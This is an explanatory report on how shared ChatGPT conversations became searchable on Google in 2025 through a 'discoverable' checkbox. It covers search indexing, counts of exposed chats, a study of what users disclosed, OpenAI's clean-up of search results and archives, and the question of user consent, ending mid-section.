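# The 2025 exposure of shared ChatGPT conversations in search engines

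## What was the "discoverable" option, and how did it put ChatGPT conversations in Google?

In late July 2025, journalists found that Google was listing thousands of users' conversations with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, some of which included intimate or identifying details. Users had shared these conversations by link, and a checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable" had allowed search engines to list them. OpenAI removed the checkbox on 31 July, a day after the first report.

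The "discoverable" option was a checkbox that let search engines list a copy of a ChatGPT conversation. Conversations start out private, in the user's own account, but the user can create a shared link, a web address that lets anyone who has it open a copy of that one conversation. For part of 2025, the window for creating shared links included the checkbox. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users that summer, according to CPO Magazine's *OpenAI Blocks ChatGPT Conversations From Indexing by Search Engines*. OpenAI later called the option a "short-lived experiment", as Morris (2025) reported in the business magazine *Fortune*. The option exposed conversations by working as OpenAI had designed it, without anyone breaking into an account.

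### What a shared link opens

ChatGPT had shared links before it had the "discoverable" checkbox. In release notes dated 24 May 2023, quoted in Virtualization Review's *Testing Now* (2023), OpenAI said it was trying the feature with a small group of testers and would extend it to all users, including those with free accounts, within weeks. Until then, people had shared ChatGPT's answers as screenshots, a method OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* calls "old and burdensome".

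The link opens a snapshot of the whole conversation as it stood when the user shared it. Later messages don't appear unless the user updates the link. Users can also share a single answer.

The copy normally carries no account name, but there have been exceptions. OpenAI's *How to Update a Shared Link* says users could choose in the sharing window whether to show their name or remain anonymous, and OpenAI's current help page, *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, warns that some older links may display it. Leaving out the account name provides only limited anonymity, because any name the user typed into the conversation stays in the copy, and uploaded images and files can appear there too.

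Anyone who has a link shared from a personal account can open it. The user cannot restrict it to particular people or give it an expiry date. (Today, only members of the same workspace can open links from company and university workspaces.) Strangers cannot open the page because they cannot guess its address. The software developer Simon Willison's term for such a page, "semi-public", seems about right. In *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, Willison (2025) used it to mean that outsiders cannot work out the address, but every recipient can read it and pass it on.

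### The sharing dialog, click by click

The user opened a conversation and clicked Share, at the top right of the screen or in the sidebar. On a desktop browser, ChatGPT showed a preview of the snapshot. The user then clicked "Create link" to generate the address.

The checkbox appeared only after that. A screenshot published by Willison shows the window before OpenAI withdrew the option. Under the title "Public link created", a notice told the user that a public link to the chat now existed and that shared chats could be managed in Settings. Below it was an unticked checkbox labeled "Make this chat discoverable", with the line "Allows it to be shown in web searches" underneath. Engadget reported in *OpenAI is removing ChatGPT conversations from Google* that this line was in a smaller, greyer font than the label. The window also contained the link's address, a "Copy link" button and icons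 for posting to LinkedIn, Reddit and X.

The option was therefore opt-in, and a user could copy the link and close the window without ticking the box. In its statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI emphasized that users had to pick a chat to share and then click a checkbox. Goodwin reproduced the statement in full in *ChatGPT kills Google-indexable chats over privacy fears*. The window already used the word "public" for the link, even though no search engine was yet allowed to list it.

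Ticking the box did not add anything to the shared copy. OpenAI's rules for shared links kept the account name and later messages private either way. Fast Company, which broke the story, reported in *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations. Concerned?* that ChatGPT did not show users' identities on the listed pages, though some people had identified themselves in what they wrote.

It is unclear whether the checkbox also appeared on phones, where sharing works differently. OpenAI notes that in a phone's browser, ChatGPT may open the phone's own sharing menu instead of its usual window. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's sharing feature has privacy risks*, whose instructions date from after the option was withdrawn, says that app users tap "Share Link" and pick a messaging or email app. Using the phone's own menu might have left no room for the checkbox, but that is a guess.

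### How a page gets into Google

No central register of web pages exists, so a search engine has to find them. Google uses a program called a crawler, which automatically fetches pages much as a browser would. The crawler revisits addresses it already knows, follows links from those pages to new ones, and works through lists of addresses that website owners submit. Google then indexes the pages, which means it analyses their text and stores it in a very large database. When somebody types in a search, Google looks for matches in that database. A page can drop out at any stage, and Google doesn't guarantee that it will fetch or index any page.

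A crawler cannot guess the address of a shared conversation. It can find a link posted on a public forum, but not one sent in a private message. Ticking the "discoverable" option therefore gave permission for a listing, but Google still had to learn the address from somewhere. OpenAI's statement does not explain how that happened. Users may have posted many of the links publicly, or OpenAI may have given Google a list.

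Website owners can keep a page out of search results with noindex, an instruction placed in the page's code or in the header that the server sends with the page. According to Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex*, Google then drops the page from its results entirely, even if other sites link to it. The crawler must fetch the page to read the instruction. If an owner adds noindex to a page that Google has already listed, the page stays listed until the crawler's next visit, which can take months for an unimportant page.

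Robots.txt is a file in which a website tells crawlers which addresses not to fetch. In its *Introduction to robots.txt*, Google warns site owners not to use the file to hide pages. If somebody posts a blocked page's address on a forum, Google's crawler can find the address there without opening the page. Google may then list the address, perhaps with the wording of the forum link, but without a description of the contents. A noindex on the blocked page would not help, because the crawler would have to fetch the page to read it.

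A bare address in search results reveals little about most web pages, but it exposes a shared ChatGPT conversation because anyone with the link can read it.

Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, ran into this combination a year later, when shared conversations with its chatbot Claude appeared in Google in July 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex*, Anthropic's robots.txt barred crawlers from the shared pages on 27 July, so Google's crawler could not read the header on those pages that was equivalent to noindex. Search Engine Journal could not establish whether both rules had been in place when Google first found the addresses. It also reports that Anthropic told the news site TechCrunch that shared links appear in search results only if people post them where crawlers can reach them. The two accounts are broadly consistent, since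 a public post reveals the address and the block then prevents Google from reading the instruction not to list it.

By 2 August 2025 OpenAI had put a noindex on shared ChatGPT pages while its robots.txt still let crawlers fetch them, according to *ChatGPT Chats Were Indexed, Then Removed From Search, But Still Remain Online* (2025), an article by the search-marketing firm Growtika. The open robots.txt, which Growtika treated as an oversight, is correct under Google's rules, because a noindex works only on pages that the crawler can reach. OpenAI did not explain in its statement what the checkbox had changed technically. Most likely, ordinary shared pages had carried a noindex all along and ticking the box removed it.

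Once the pages were in Google's index, a site search, which restricts results to one website or part of it, could list them together. According to Google's *site* documentation, the searcher can enter a whole domain or just the opening characters that a group of addresses shares. Every ChatGPT shared link opens with the same characters, which OpenAI publishes so that recipients can recognise a genuine link. Fast Company found the conversations by running a site search on those characters, which returned chats from unrelated people in a single list. The chats did not have to compete with the rest of the web for a place near the top, as they would in an ordinary search, and the searcher did not need to know the name of anyone in the results.

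### One conversation at three levels of openness

A hypothetical user, Marta, is a nurse two months behind on her rent who asks ChatGPT to help her write to her landlord. She explains why she ran out of money, mentioning an illness and a divorce. The finished letter includes her full name and address. At this stage the chat is private because opening it requires her login, which other users and search engine crawlers don't have.

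Marta wants her brother's opinion, so she creates a shared link, leaves the box unchecked and sends him the address in a message. Her brother and anyone he forwards the message to can now read the page. When Marta goes back to ChatGPT that evening to ask about taking a second job, the shared copy does not include those messages. It also leaves out her account name, but it does contain the letter, including the signature.

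If Marta had ticked the box, her brother would have received exactly the same page, but search engines would have had permission to list it. Google's crawler might never have found the address, and then the tick would have made no practical difference. If Google did find and index the page, a neighbour who searched for Marta's name could find the letter, as could a stranger running a site search who had never heard of her. Marta would probably not know, because ChatGPT, according to Growtika, didn't alert users when a chat entered a search index or show them how many people had viewed it.

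### When the option appeared

OpenAI never formally announced the discoverable option, and CPO Magazine concluded that its start date was unclear. Goodwin wrote that it "rolled out quietly". Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Is Pulling Shared ChatGPT Chats From Google Search* dates it to "earlier this year" (2025), while Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just pulled a controversial ChatGPT feature* lists it among the previous week's new AI features.

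Archived copies of OpenAI's own help page are better evidence of when the option launched. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* shows two of them side by side. In the version of 26 April 2025, OpenAI told users that shared links "are not indexed by search engines". In the version from two days later, it told them that shared links did not appear in public search results by default, but that they could "manually enable the link to be indexed by search engines when sharing". OpenAI evidently rewrote the page between those dates. A company may update its documentation somewhat before or after a feature reaches users, so the date of the checkbox is less certain than the date of the text. Still, the change suggests that the option was about three months old when OpenAI withdrew it, which is hard to reconcile with a launch in the last week of July.

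The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1186* (2025) reports that the Internet Archive had saved many of the "discoverable" chats by June 2024. This shows that people were sharing ChatGPT conversations by then and that copies already existed outside OpenAI's site, but not that anyone had ticked OpenAI's "discoverable" checkbox. Shared links had existed since 2023, and an archive can save any open page whose address it has, whether or not search engines may list that page. The entry also uses "discoverable" for shared conversations from the chatbots of six companies, so the word doesn't show that OpenAI's checkbox existed at the time.

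## How many conversations were exposed, and what did they reveal?

Published counts of the exposed conversations range from about 4,500 to more than 130,000, mainly because journalists and researchers counted different things. The best available figure for ChatGPT conversations that Google had listed is close to 100,000. Most of the chats seem to have been harmless. Some contained names, health problems, confidential contracts or accounts of abuse, but nobody has a good measurement of how many.

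### What journalists found in the listed chats

Fast Company reported on 30 July 2025 that its Google site search had returned nearly 4,500 conversations. It warned that the full count was probably higher, because Google may not index every shared page. In these conversations, people wrote about addiction, physical abuse and serious mental health problems, and some feared that AI models were spying on them. One user wrote in detail about sex, family and trauma. Many other chats contained nothing personal.

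*Fast Company* chose not to link to the conversations or describe them in detail. That protected the users, but it also means readers can't tell how common the intimate chats were. Accounts differ on whether the chats gave names. Morris, summarising the story for *Fortune*, wrote that they held no directly identifying information, only details that could help somebody work out who the user was. *Fast Company*, whose reporter had seen the chats, mentioned users' names and locations.

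A much larger collection surfaced within a week. Joseph Cox's 404 Media article *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* (2025) described a dataset of nearly 100,000 chats that a researcher had downloaded automatically after Google indexed them. The researcher was not allowed to discuss the project publicly, so 404 Media withheld their name.

The dataset included alleged non-disclosure agreements, discussions of confidential contracts, questions about relationships and many requests for LinkedIn posts. One business owner named the business when asking for a contract. Other chats showed no account name but contained people's names and other identifying details.

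OpenAI did not dispute the figure of around 100,000, but it did not confirm it either, and its statement to Cox gave no count. Cox does not explain how the researcher reached so many pages when Fast Company's search had shown a few thousand. Google may have displayed only a fraction of the pages it had stored.

### Why the counts do not make a total

*ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025), an article by the online investigative outlet Digital Digging, reported that OpenAI had removed nearly 50,000 chats from Google's index. Digital Digging and a Belgian researcher had also found 110,000 ChatGPT conversations in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* gives a higher figure for the archive, but it covers several companies' chatbots.

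Academics used the same archive. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compiled 102,740 ChatGPT conversations from links found there. *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed study of what people disclose in shared chats, took links from both web archives and search engines.

| Figure | What it is a count of | Chatbots | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
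| Nearly 4,500 | Results shown by a Google site search | ChatGPT | Fast Company |
| Nearly 100,000 | Indexed chats that a researcher scraped | ChatGPT | 404 Media |
| Nearly 50,000 | Chats de-indexed from Google | ChatGPT | Digital Digging |
| 110,000 | Chats in the Internet Archive | ChatGPT | Digital Digging |
| More than 130,000 | Chats in the Internet Archive | Several | 404 Media |
| 102,740 | Chats found through the Internet Archive and analysed | ChatGPT | Yan and colleagues |
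| 87,035 | Chats from archives and search engines, analysed | ChatGPT | Mollaeefar and colleagues |

Adding these figures would count many conversations several times. A chat that a user made discoverable in May 2025 could have appeared in Fast Company's search, the researcher's scrape and the Internet Archive, and OpenAI could then have had it removed from Google. The archive-based collections probably overlap heavily because they were taken from the same store of pages in the same year. How far the 404 Media dataset overlaps with them is unknown.

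The Irish Times' *Thousands of ChatGPT conversations accessible online despite efforts to erase them* (2025) reports that some 50,000 conversations were "scrubbed" and more than 100,000 remained accessible. The first number refers to Google's index and the second to the Internet Archive, and some of the 50,000 may well be among the archived chats. The figures therefore don't show that OpenAI had dealt with a third of a total of 150,000.

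The copies saved by June 2024 suggest that chats could be archived even if their authors had not ticked the "discoverable" box. Digital Digging noted that users had made the archived chats public by clicking Share, a step before the checkbox. The archive figures therefore measure the exposure of shared links in general, and only the search-engine figures relate directly to the discoverable option.

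All these numbers are tiny beside ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users. If each of 100,000 chats came from a different person, about one weekly user in 7,000 would have been affected. According to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, users were sending about 29,000 messages a second in mid-2025, so 100,000 conversations of five messages each would amount to about 17 seconds of traffic. But because most conversations never had a shared link, it would be more useful to compare the exposed chats with the number of links people created while the checkbox existed, or with the number of boxes they ticked. OpenAI gave neither figure in its statement.

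### What people disclosed in 100,342 shared chats

Mollaeefar and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to measure what people had disclosed. In August 2025 they collected shared conversations from three chatbots and analysed 100,342 of them: 87,035 from ChatGPT, 10,736 from Google's Gemini and 2,571 from Microsoft's Copilot. They had started with 102,683 ChatGPT links, but many no longer opened.

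The researchers removed the chatbots' replies and checked the users' messages in two stages. First, pattern-matching software looked for items with a fixed format, such as email addresses, phone numbers and social security numbers, and replaced each with a coded placeholder. Then a language model running on the researchers' own machine analysed the text in context. It could catch a passing mention of an illness, or details that are harmless separately but might identify someone together, such as a city, an employer and a rare disease.

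The model sorted each disclosure into one or more of 12 categories and scored it from 1 to 4 on how sensitive it was, how directly it identified a person, and whether the user included the private information itself or only alluded to it.

The model flagged at least one disclosure in 8,131 conversations, or 8.1% of the total. The ChatGPT figure is more relevant to this incident: 6,135 conversations, or 7.0%. Copilot's rate of 37% raised the overall average despite its small sample. Location was the largest category, with 3,485 disclosures, followed by profile details such as names and jobs, with 2,217. The model also found 327 disclosures about health and 250 involving passwords or other login credentials.

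The model rated 76.1% of the 9,623 disclosures as low-risk, 20.6% as high-risk and 2.6% as critical, with a handful in between. One conversation could contain several disclosures, so the high-risk and critical ones appeared in at most 2.2% of the chats.

A chat could be rated critical even if a stranger could not identify the user from it. Under the scoring rules, any actual health information raises the rating to critical. In one of the paper's examples, the user described symptoms and medication without giving a name, and the model gave the chat the lowest possible score for identifiability.

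Mollaeefar and colleagues also found that in 407 long conversations with at least one disclosure, 709 of the 1,182 disclosures (60%) came in the last quarter of the user's messages. They suggest that people may relax as a conversation goes on, but acknowledge that users may simply give background first and specifics later. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The finding is also based on only 0.4% of the conversations, so it is weak evidence about the typical shared chat, in which the user wrote only 335 characters.

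Long conversations were about 2.5 times as likely as short ones to contain a disclosure. But the long ones had at least forty times as much user text as the typical conversation, which gave users more chances to mention something private, even if they didn't become less guarded.

### How reliable is the 8% figure?

To test the model, three privacy experts reviewed 200 of the conversations. By majority vote, they found disclosures in 100 and none in the other 100. The model had flagged 69 of the conversations with disclosures and 14 of those without. Its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was therefore 69 out of 83, or 0.83. Its recall, the share of conversations with disclosures that it flagged, was 0.69.

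The experts' verdicts are a little less reliable than a three-way vote suggests, because two of the three experts settled their differences before the vote, so the third could never change the result. The third expert disagreed with them in 30 of the 200 cases.

It is tempting to use the error rates from this test to correct the 8.1%, but the arithmetic breaks down. The model wrongly flagged 14% of the clean chats in the sample. At that rate, a collection of 100,342 perfectly clean conversations would have produced about 14,000 flags, and the model flagged only 8,131 conversations in all. More formally, if *p* is the true share of chats with a disclosure, the model should flag a share of

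0.69*p* + 0.14(1 − *p*).

For any *p* between 0 and 1 this is at least 0.14, well above the 0.081 that the model actually flagged.

The researchers stratified the sample, deliberately including chats with and without privacy issues, and half of the 200 turned out to contain disclosures. Clean chats that the model could mistake for disclosures were probably much more common in this sample than in the full collection, which would inflate the 14%.

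An estimate based on the model's misses is just as doubtful. The model missed disclosures in 31 of the 117 chats it had passed as clean. If it missed them at the same rate in all the chats it passed, about 31% of all chats would contain a disclosure. However, the researchers do not describe their sampling in enough detail to show whether those 117 chats were typical. The 8.1% is best read as the share of chats that this model flagged.

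In the 200 chats, the model reported location disclosures 24 times, while the experts reported about 12 on average. The model often counted the mere mention of a city as a disclosure. Location is the largest category in the full results, but this overcounting makes its size doubtful. The model also missed many profile details, especially jobs and employers.

The severity ratings add to that doubt. Under the scoring rules, a real address in a public chat should be rated at least high-risk. But the model flagged 3,429 addresses and rated only 2,231 disclosures of any kind as high-risk or critical. So either more than a thousand of the flagged addresses were something vaguer than a real address, or the model applied the rules inconsistently.

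Other choices by the researchers probably made the 8.1% figure too low. They did not analyse uploaded files or the chatbots' replies, although their manual check found uploaded CVs and medical prescriptions, as well as replies that revealed private details the chatbot had retained from earlier conversations. Their categories also left out religion, race, political opinion and sexual orientation, which they considered too hard to detect reliably.

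### Other samples, and what they miss

In November 2025, the *Washington Post* analysed the subjects of 47,000 shared chats dated June 2024 to August 2025. Slashdot, a technology news site, quoted its main finding that people were overwhelmingly using ChatGPT for advice and companionship rather than productivity. The *Post* took its chats from the Internet Archive, so they too include conversations whose users may never have ticked the box.

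SafetyDetectives, a cybersecurity review site, examined a much smaller sample of 1,000 chats. Information Security Buzz reported that nearly 60% of the conversations the site flagged were "professional consultations", in which users asked for help they might otherwise seek from a lawyer or counsellor. Some users pasted full CVs with addresses and phone numbers. The percentage applies only to the flagged chats, not to the whole sample.

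The word counts reported from this analysis cannot all be right. In *Leaked ChatGPT Chats*, an article for the news site Hackread, Waqas reports that the sample contained more than 43 million words, that over half of them were in 100 chats, and that the longest chat had 116,024 words. Those 100 chats would then average more than 215,000 words each, nearly twice the length of the longest. The examples may still be accurate, but the statistics need checking against the original data.

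None of these collections is a representative sample of how people use ChatGPT. Yan and colleagues point out that people probably share chats they consider appropriate or valuable. They found less toxic language in the shared conversations they studied than earlier researchers had found in WildChat, a collection of chats from people who agreed to be recorded in exchange for free access. Mollaeefar and colleagues infer that unshared chats may contain more private material. That is plausible, but people could also be more likely to share private conversations, since someone going through a divorce has more reason to show a friend the chat than someone fixing a spreadsheet.

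OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which draws on wider data, describes self-expression as a niche use and reports that three-quarters of conversations are about practical guidance, information or writing. This seems to conflict with the *Post*'s emphasis on companionship, but the two may have defined their categories differently, so the comparison is inconclusive.

Estimates of health disclosures differ even more. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that a classifier found personal health information in 21.3% of 179,057 ChatGPT logs, whereas Mollaeefar and colleagues' model found only 327 health disclosures in 100,342 chats. Differences in which chats were sampled are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The classifier used a broader definition, which counted a user's age, gender or occupation if given as context for a health or fitness question.

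### Did anyone come to harm?

There is much better evidence of what strangers could read than of what they did with it. Pradeep Sanyal, who advises company boards on AI, told The Irish Times that the exposed material could lead to reputational damage, regulatory scrutiny or, in some countries, danger to the user. Digital Digging provided some support for the concern about users' safety when it described an archived chat criticising an authoritarian government. It believed people could trace the chat's author from the context.

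These are warnings about what might happen. Fast Company, Cox and Digital Digging described the conversations but did not report any later harm to a named user, and Mollaeefar and colleagues had no contact with the people in their data. These sources therefore don't establish whether anyone was harmed. A person who lost a job offer or was defrauded might never learn that a search result was the cause, and anyone who did would have good reason not to publicise it. The people whom users wrote about are even less likely to know. The *Chatbot Confessions* model detected names 1,492 times, and some belonged to people who had not shared anything themselves.

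## How did OpenAI respond, and did removing the option undo the exposure?

OpenAI withdrew the option to make shared chats discoverable about a day after the first report, and the chats disappeared from Google almost as quickly. But other search engines kept listing some of them, many of the pages still opened on ChatGPT's own site, and the Internet Archive held about 110,000 of the chats until some point in the second half of 2025. By the time the archived copies became inaccessible, journalists and researchers had downloaded large sets that OpenAI could not recall.

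### From "sufficiently clear" to withdrawal

OpenAI and Google both declined to comment before Fast Company published its story on Wednesday 30 July 2025. On Thursday, Fast Company reported OpenAI's first defence, that the checkbox was labelled in a way that was "sufficiently clear". Ars Technica's *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results* (2025) attributes that phrase to the company, while Engadget attributes it to Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer. Stuckey announced on X that Thursday that OpenAI was removing the option.

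In the post, which Goodwin reproduced, Stuckey described the option as a "short-lived experiment to help people discover useful conversations". He pointed to the two-step opt-in but said OpenAI withdrew the feature because it created too many opportunities for people to share things by accident. He did not retract the earlier defence, although OpenAI no longer treated the label as a sufficient answer. The two positions are compatible, since people can tick a clearly labelled box by mistake.

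Stuckey also promised that OpenAI would work to remove the listed pages from "the relevant search engines", and said that the removal of the checkbox would reach all users by the next morning, Friday 1 August. Ars Technica interpreted the Friday deadline as covering the search engines too. But Stuckey described a change "rolling out to all users", which more likely refers to the checkbox. If so, he set no date for clearing the search results.

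OpenAI added little after that. A spokesperson confirmed to PCMag that the experiment was over, and the company declined to comment to Ars Technica. When 404 Media asked about the dataset of nearly 100,000 chats, OpenAI sent the text of Stuckey's post.

### What each remedy could reach

Suppose Marta, the hypothetical nurse who asked ChatGPT for help with a letter to her landlord, had ticked the box in June and Google had listed her page. Removing the checkbox on 31 July would have stopped other users from making the same choice, but it would not have removed her page from Google's index.

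The noindex instruction that OpenAI had added by 2 August would have removed Marta's page from the search index when the crawler next visited. *ChatGPT's chats are being indexed by Google* (Kravcenko, 2025), an article for a search-optimisation company, reported a second change to the pages' code. OpenAI had named ChatGPT's homepage as the preferred version of every shared page, which discourages search engines from listing the pages separately. Neither change disabled the link, so Marta's brother could still open it, as could anyone who had copied the address from Google in July.

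A removal request works faster. According to Kravcenko, Google's removal tool lets website owners hide pages from its results within minutes, but only for about six months, so they still need a noindex for the long term. Growtika reported that OpenAI asked Google to remove the pages, and Kravcenko thought OpenAI had probably used this tool. Ars Technica noted that the tool doesn't affect other search engines.

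Marta could not have done any of this herself, because only the website's owner can change the page's code or use the owner's removal tool. But she could delete the link, the original conversation or her whole account, and according to OpenAI's help page, any of these stops the shared page from opening. Turning off chat history leaves existing links working.

Deleting the link is the most thorough remedy available to a user, but it is incomplete. Windows Central warned that the search result might not disappear immediately. If Marta's brother had replied to the shared conversation, ChatGPT would have created a copy in his account, which her deletion would not affect. OpenAI might also have kept the conversation on its servers, because a court order, which the company was fighting, required it at the time to preserve deleted chats. Any copy of the page saved by a web archive or a stranger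 would have survived all four remedies.

### Google cleared first, Bing and DuckDuckGo later

PCMag's *After Backlash, ChatGPT Removes Option to Have Private Chats Indexed by Google*, updated while OpenAI was still rolling out the removal, reported that a site search on Google no longer returned any shared chats, but that Bing and DuckDuckGo still showed them.

Kravcenko also found nothing left in Google on 2 August, but counted about a million shared pages in Bing. I would be wary of any uncorroborated count, and this one is ten times the best count for Google.

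The totals that search engines display are rough estimates, so Bing's total is weak evidence of how many chats it listed. Cybersecurity News' *Search Engines are Indexing ChatGPT Conversations!* compared search engines later that August and found almost nothing in Google, a few chats in Bing and many in DuckDuckGo. Bing may have removed most of the chats by then. Kravcenko blamed its delay on a crawler that revisits pages less often than Google's, and on OpenAI's apparent failure to use Bing's removal tools, though he was judging that from outside OpenAI.

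Google placed the responsibility on OpenAI. A spokesperson told Ars Technica that no search engine "controls what pages are made public on the web" and that publishers have "full control" over indexing. MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* reported that Google repeated the statement a year later, when chats from Anthropic's Claude turned up in its results. The argument is mostly right, since OpenAI made the pages public and offered the option to list them in search, and the chats disappeared from Google's results soon after OpenAI acted. But "full control" goes too far, because a publisher cannot decide when each search engine will return to read the indexing instruction on a page.

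The timing of the clean-up mattered because the news had drawn attention to the chats. A chart from the search-analytics company Ahrefs, published by Growtika, shows estimated search traffic to shared ChatGPT pages rising sharply just before OpenAI acted and then collapsing. Some of those visitors had probably read about the exposure and searched for the chats.

### The copies in the Internet Archive

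Nearly 50,000 chats had disappeared from Google within days after OpenAI withdrew the option. But the clean-up missed the Wayback Machine, where Henk van Ess of Digital Digging and the Belgian researcher Nicolas Deleur found 110,000 chats. The Internet Archive served these complete conversations from its own computers, so they remained readable even if the original link was dead.

The Irish Times wrote on 11 August that the chats were still accessible "through internet searches", which is a little misleading because Van Ess had reported that they no longer appeared in Google. Readers had to go to the Archive to find them. This made it much less likely that a neighbour or employer would find a chat by chance, but did little to stop a determined searcher.

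Van Ess asked Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, whether OpenAI had tried to have the copies taken down. Graham replied that the Archive had not received any large-scale request to exclude ChatGPT's shared pages. If OpenAI asked, he said, "we would probably honor that request". Van Ess also contacted OpenAI, which did not respond.

A request from OpenAI would not have covered all of the more than 130,000 archived chats that 404 Media reported. Some were conversations with Claude and xAI's Grok, and OpenAI had no authority over its competitors' pages.

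The archived copies of the ChatGPT conversations eventually became inaccessible. In his newsletter *Fetching websites from the Wayback Machine*, the cybersecurity reporter Hakan described downloading more than 10,000 of them over about three days. When he returned a few days later for the rest, the Archive refused every request. The newsletter is undated, but he published a follow-up, *The Curious Case of ChatGPT-share*, on 12 December 2025, so access ended between mid-August and that date.

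Hakan concluded that the Archive had removed the chats. But the error he received means a server is refusing access, so the Archive may have hidden its copies without erasing them. He did not find out who had asked for this. Given Graham's statement, it was most likely OpenAI, but neither organisation has confirmed such a request in these accounts.

By then, others had copied the chats. Hakan still had about 15,000 pages in December. The anonymous researcher in 404 Media's story had nearly 100,000, and the *Washington Post* and two academic teams had collected their own sets. Mollaeefar and colleagues say they will not publish their collection and will delete it after the study, but their commitment does not bind anyone else who downloaded the chats.

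In his follow-up, Hakan reported that he had noticed internet addresses, which can indicate a user's approximate location, in the code of the archived pages. He worried that they belonged to the people who had shared the chats, but they apparently belonged to the Archive's own machines. When a colleague opened a shared page from two different connections, the address changed each time, which showed that ChatGPT was recording the viewer's address.

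### What became of the shared links

De-indexing left the original pages in place. On 5 August, 404 Media reported that the chats it had examined were still open to anyone on ChatGPT's website. At some point that month, Mollaeefar and colleagues retrieved 88,733 conversations from 102,683 ChatGPT links, or 86%. Some of the failures were technical, so the share of links that still worked may have been higher.

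Those links no longer open, according to their 2026 paper. The researchers attribute this to chatbot companies changing how sharing works or removing old shared content after the public backlash. They do not say what OpenAI did or when. If it disabled the old links, it eventually went much further than Stuckey had promised, and it also broke links that people had posted deliberately and wanted to keep.

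Users can still create shared links, but without the discoverable option. OpenAI had rewritten its FAQ answer about shared links and search engines in April 2025, and Windows Central found that answer still online just after OpenAI withdrew the option. By June 2026, the answer was gone. The FAQ advised against sharing sensitive content but did not mention search engines or explain whether a link posted in public could appear in search results.

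The FAQ also states that shared links "will not include your name or any other personal information", but this is true of account details at most.

### Was it a good response?

The strongest point in OpenAI's favor is that it removed the feature within about a day of the first report, even though some people liked it. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls chat sharing tool after Google search privacy scare* gave the company credit for acting quickly. One user quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Flips Switch After Google Indexes Private Chats In Search* thought the company had overreacted and should have put up a bigger warning instead.

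Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at the University of Oxford, told Fast Company that technology companies use the public as "guinea pigs" by releasing a product and waiting to see whether anyone complains. This fits what happened, since the option had probably been available for three months and OpenAI withdrew it only after press coverage. However, nothing in these reports shows that OpenAI knew about the accidental sharing before 30 July.

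OpenAI's clean-up was less impressive than its withdrawal of the option. The company could not retrieve chats from strangers' computers, and it had a reasonable argument against disabling every shared link overnight, because many users had sent theirs on purpose. Its delay in asking the Internet Archive to remove copies is harder to defend. Graham had said publicly that a request would probably succeed, yet the copies were still available on 11 August, and Hakan downloaded thousands before access ended. An earlier request would have kept at least some of those chats out of other people's collections.

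Stuckey explained the option's purpose, how it worked and why OpenAI was withdrawing it, which is more than many companies offer in a first statement. He did not say how many chats search engines had listed, when the experiment had begun or that copies existed elsewhere. "Short-lived" was also a generous description, since the experiment lasted about three months. Ars Technica drew a contrast with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman had recently called it "very screwed up" that a court could force the company to hand over users' chats, but was less openly critical of OpenAI's own part in exposing them.

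Stuckey also did not mention notifying the people whose chats had been listed. OpenAI could clear Google's results without their help, but only they could decide whether to delete a link, warn a relative named in the conversation or change a password they had pasted into it. Without a notice, someone like Marta would have had to see the story in the news and remember ticking a box weeks earlier.

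## Did users consent, and what would a better design have done?

According to OpenAI, everyone whose chat became searchable had ticked a box to allow it. But informed consent also requires people to know what the box did, and no source has data on how many users misunderstood it. Both sides therefore argue from the dialog itself, how private some of the chats were, and similar incidents at other companies.

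### The case that users consented

The option was off by default. Users had to create a link and then tick a box next to a notice that mentioned web searches. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI kills “short-lived experiment” where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (2025) called it "entirely opt-in". Fast Company criticized OpenAI but acknowledged that OpenAI also warned users not to share sensitive information and let them delete links at any time. Willison saw many commenters who thought the option was clear and were baffled that anyone could find it confusing.

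Some users probably wanted an audience. Someone who spent an hour with ChatGPT working out why a common printer keeps jamming might be glad for strangers to find the answer. People also post things on social networks that they later regret, and few would say the network published those posts without consent.

### The case that many did not understand

Willison thought users had good reason to be confused. He called "discoverable" insider jargon and said that the line beneath it, though better, still assumed a lot of knowledge. Users had to understand how a semi-public link works and realise that "web searches" meant public search engines such as Google, rather than a private search feature within ChatGPT. Many would not have read the notice, because people skip through dialogs to finish what they came to do.

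He also argues that even careful readers could misunderstand the checkbox. Hardly anyone who shares a chat wants it in Google, so a user could reasonably conclude that the box must do something else.

Fast Company pointed out that people might click Share to send a chat to a close friend over WhatsApp, or to save the address for later. This explains why they opened the window, but not why they ticked the box, since the link worked without it. Some may have ticked it because they thought their friend could not open the chat otherwise. That is a guess, but the box appeared in the same window as the link they were about to copy, and the explanation was in small grey type.

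Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, told Fast Company that she already knew chatbot data was not private, but that "not private" can mean many things. A user may accept that OpenAI can read a chat without accepting that a neighbour can. Véliz found it "astonishing" that Google was logging such sensitive conversations, and concluded that OpenAI does not take privacy seriously. The design is weak evidence for that conclusion, since a company indifferent to privacy could have ticked the box in advance.

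Rachel Tobac, who runs the security company SocialProof Security, told Fast Company that people expect to use tools like ChatGPT "completely privately" and that many don't realize some features could expose their questions. She gave no figures, and a survey of ChatGPT users suggests that she overstates people's expectation of privacy.

### How ChatGPT users regard their conversations

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Of these, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents rated them as more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls. Nearly half had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT.

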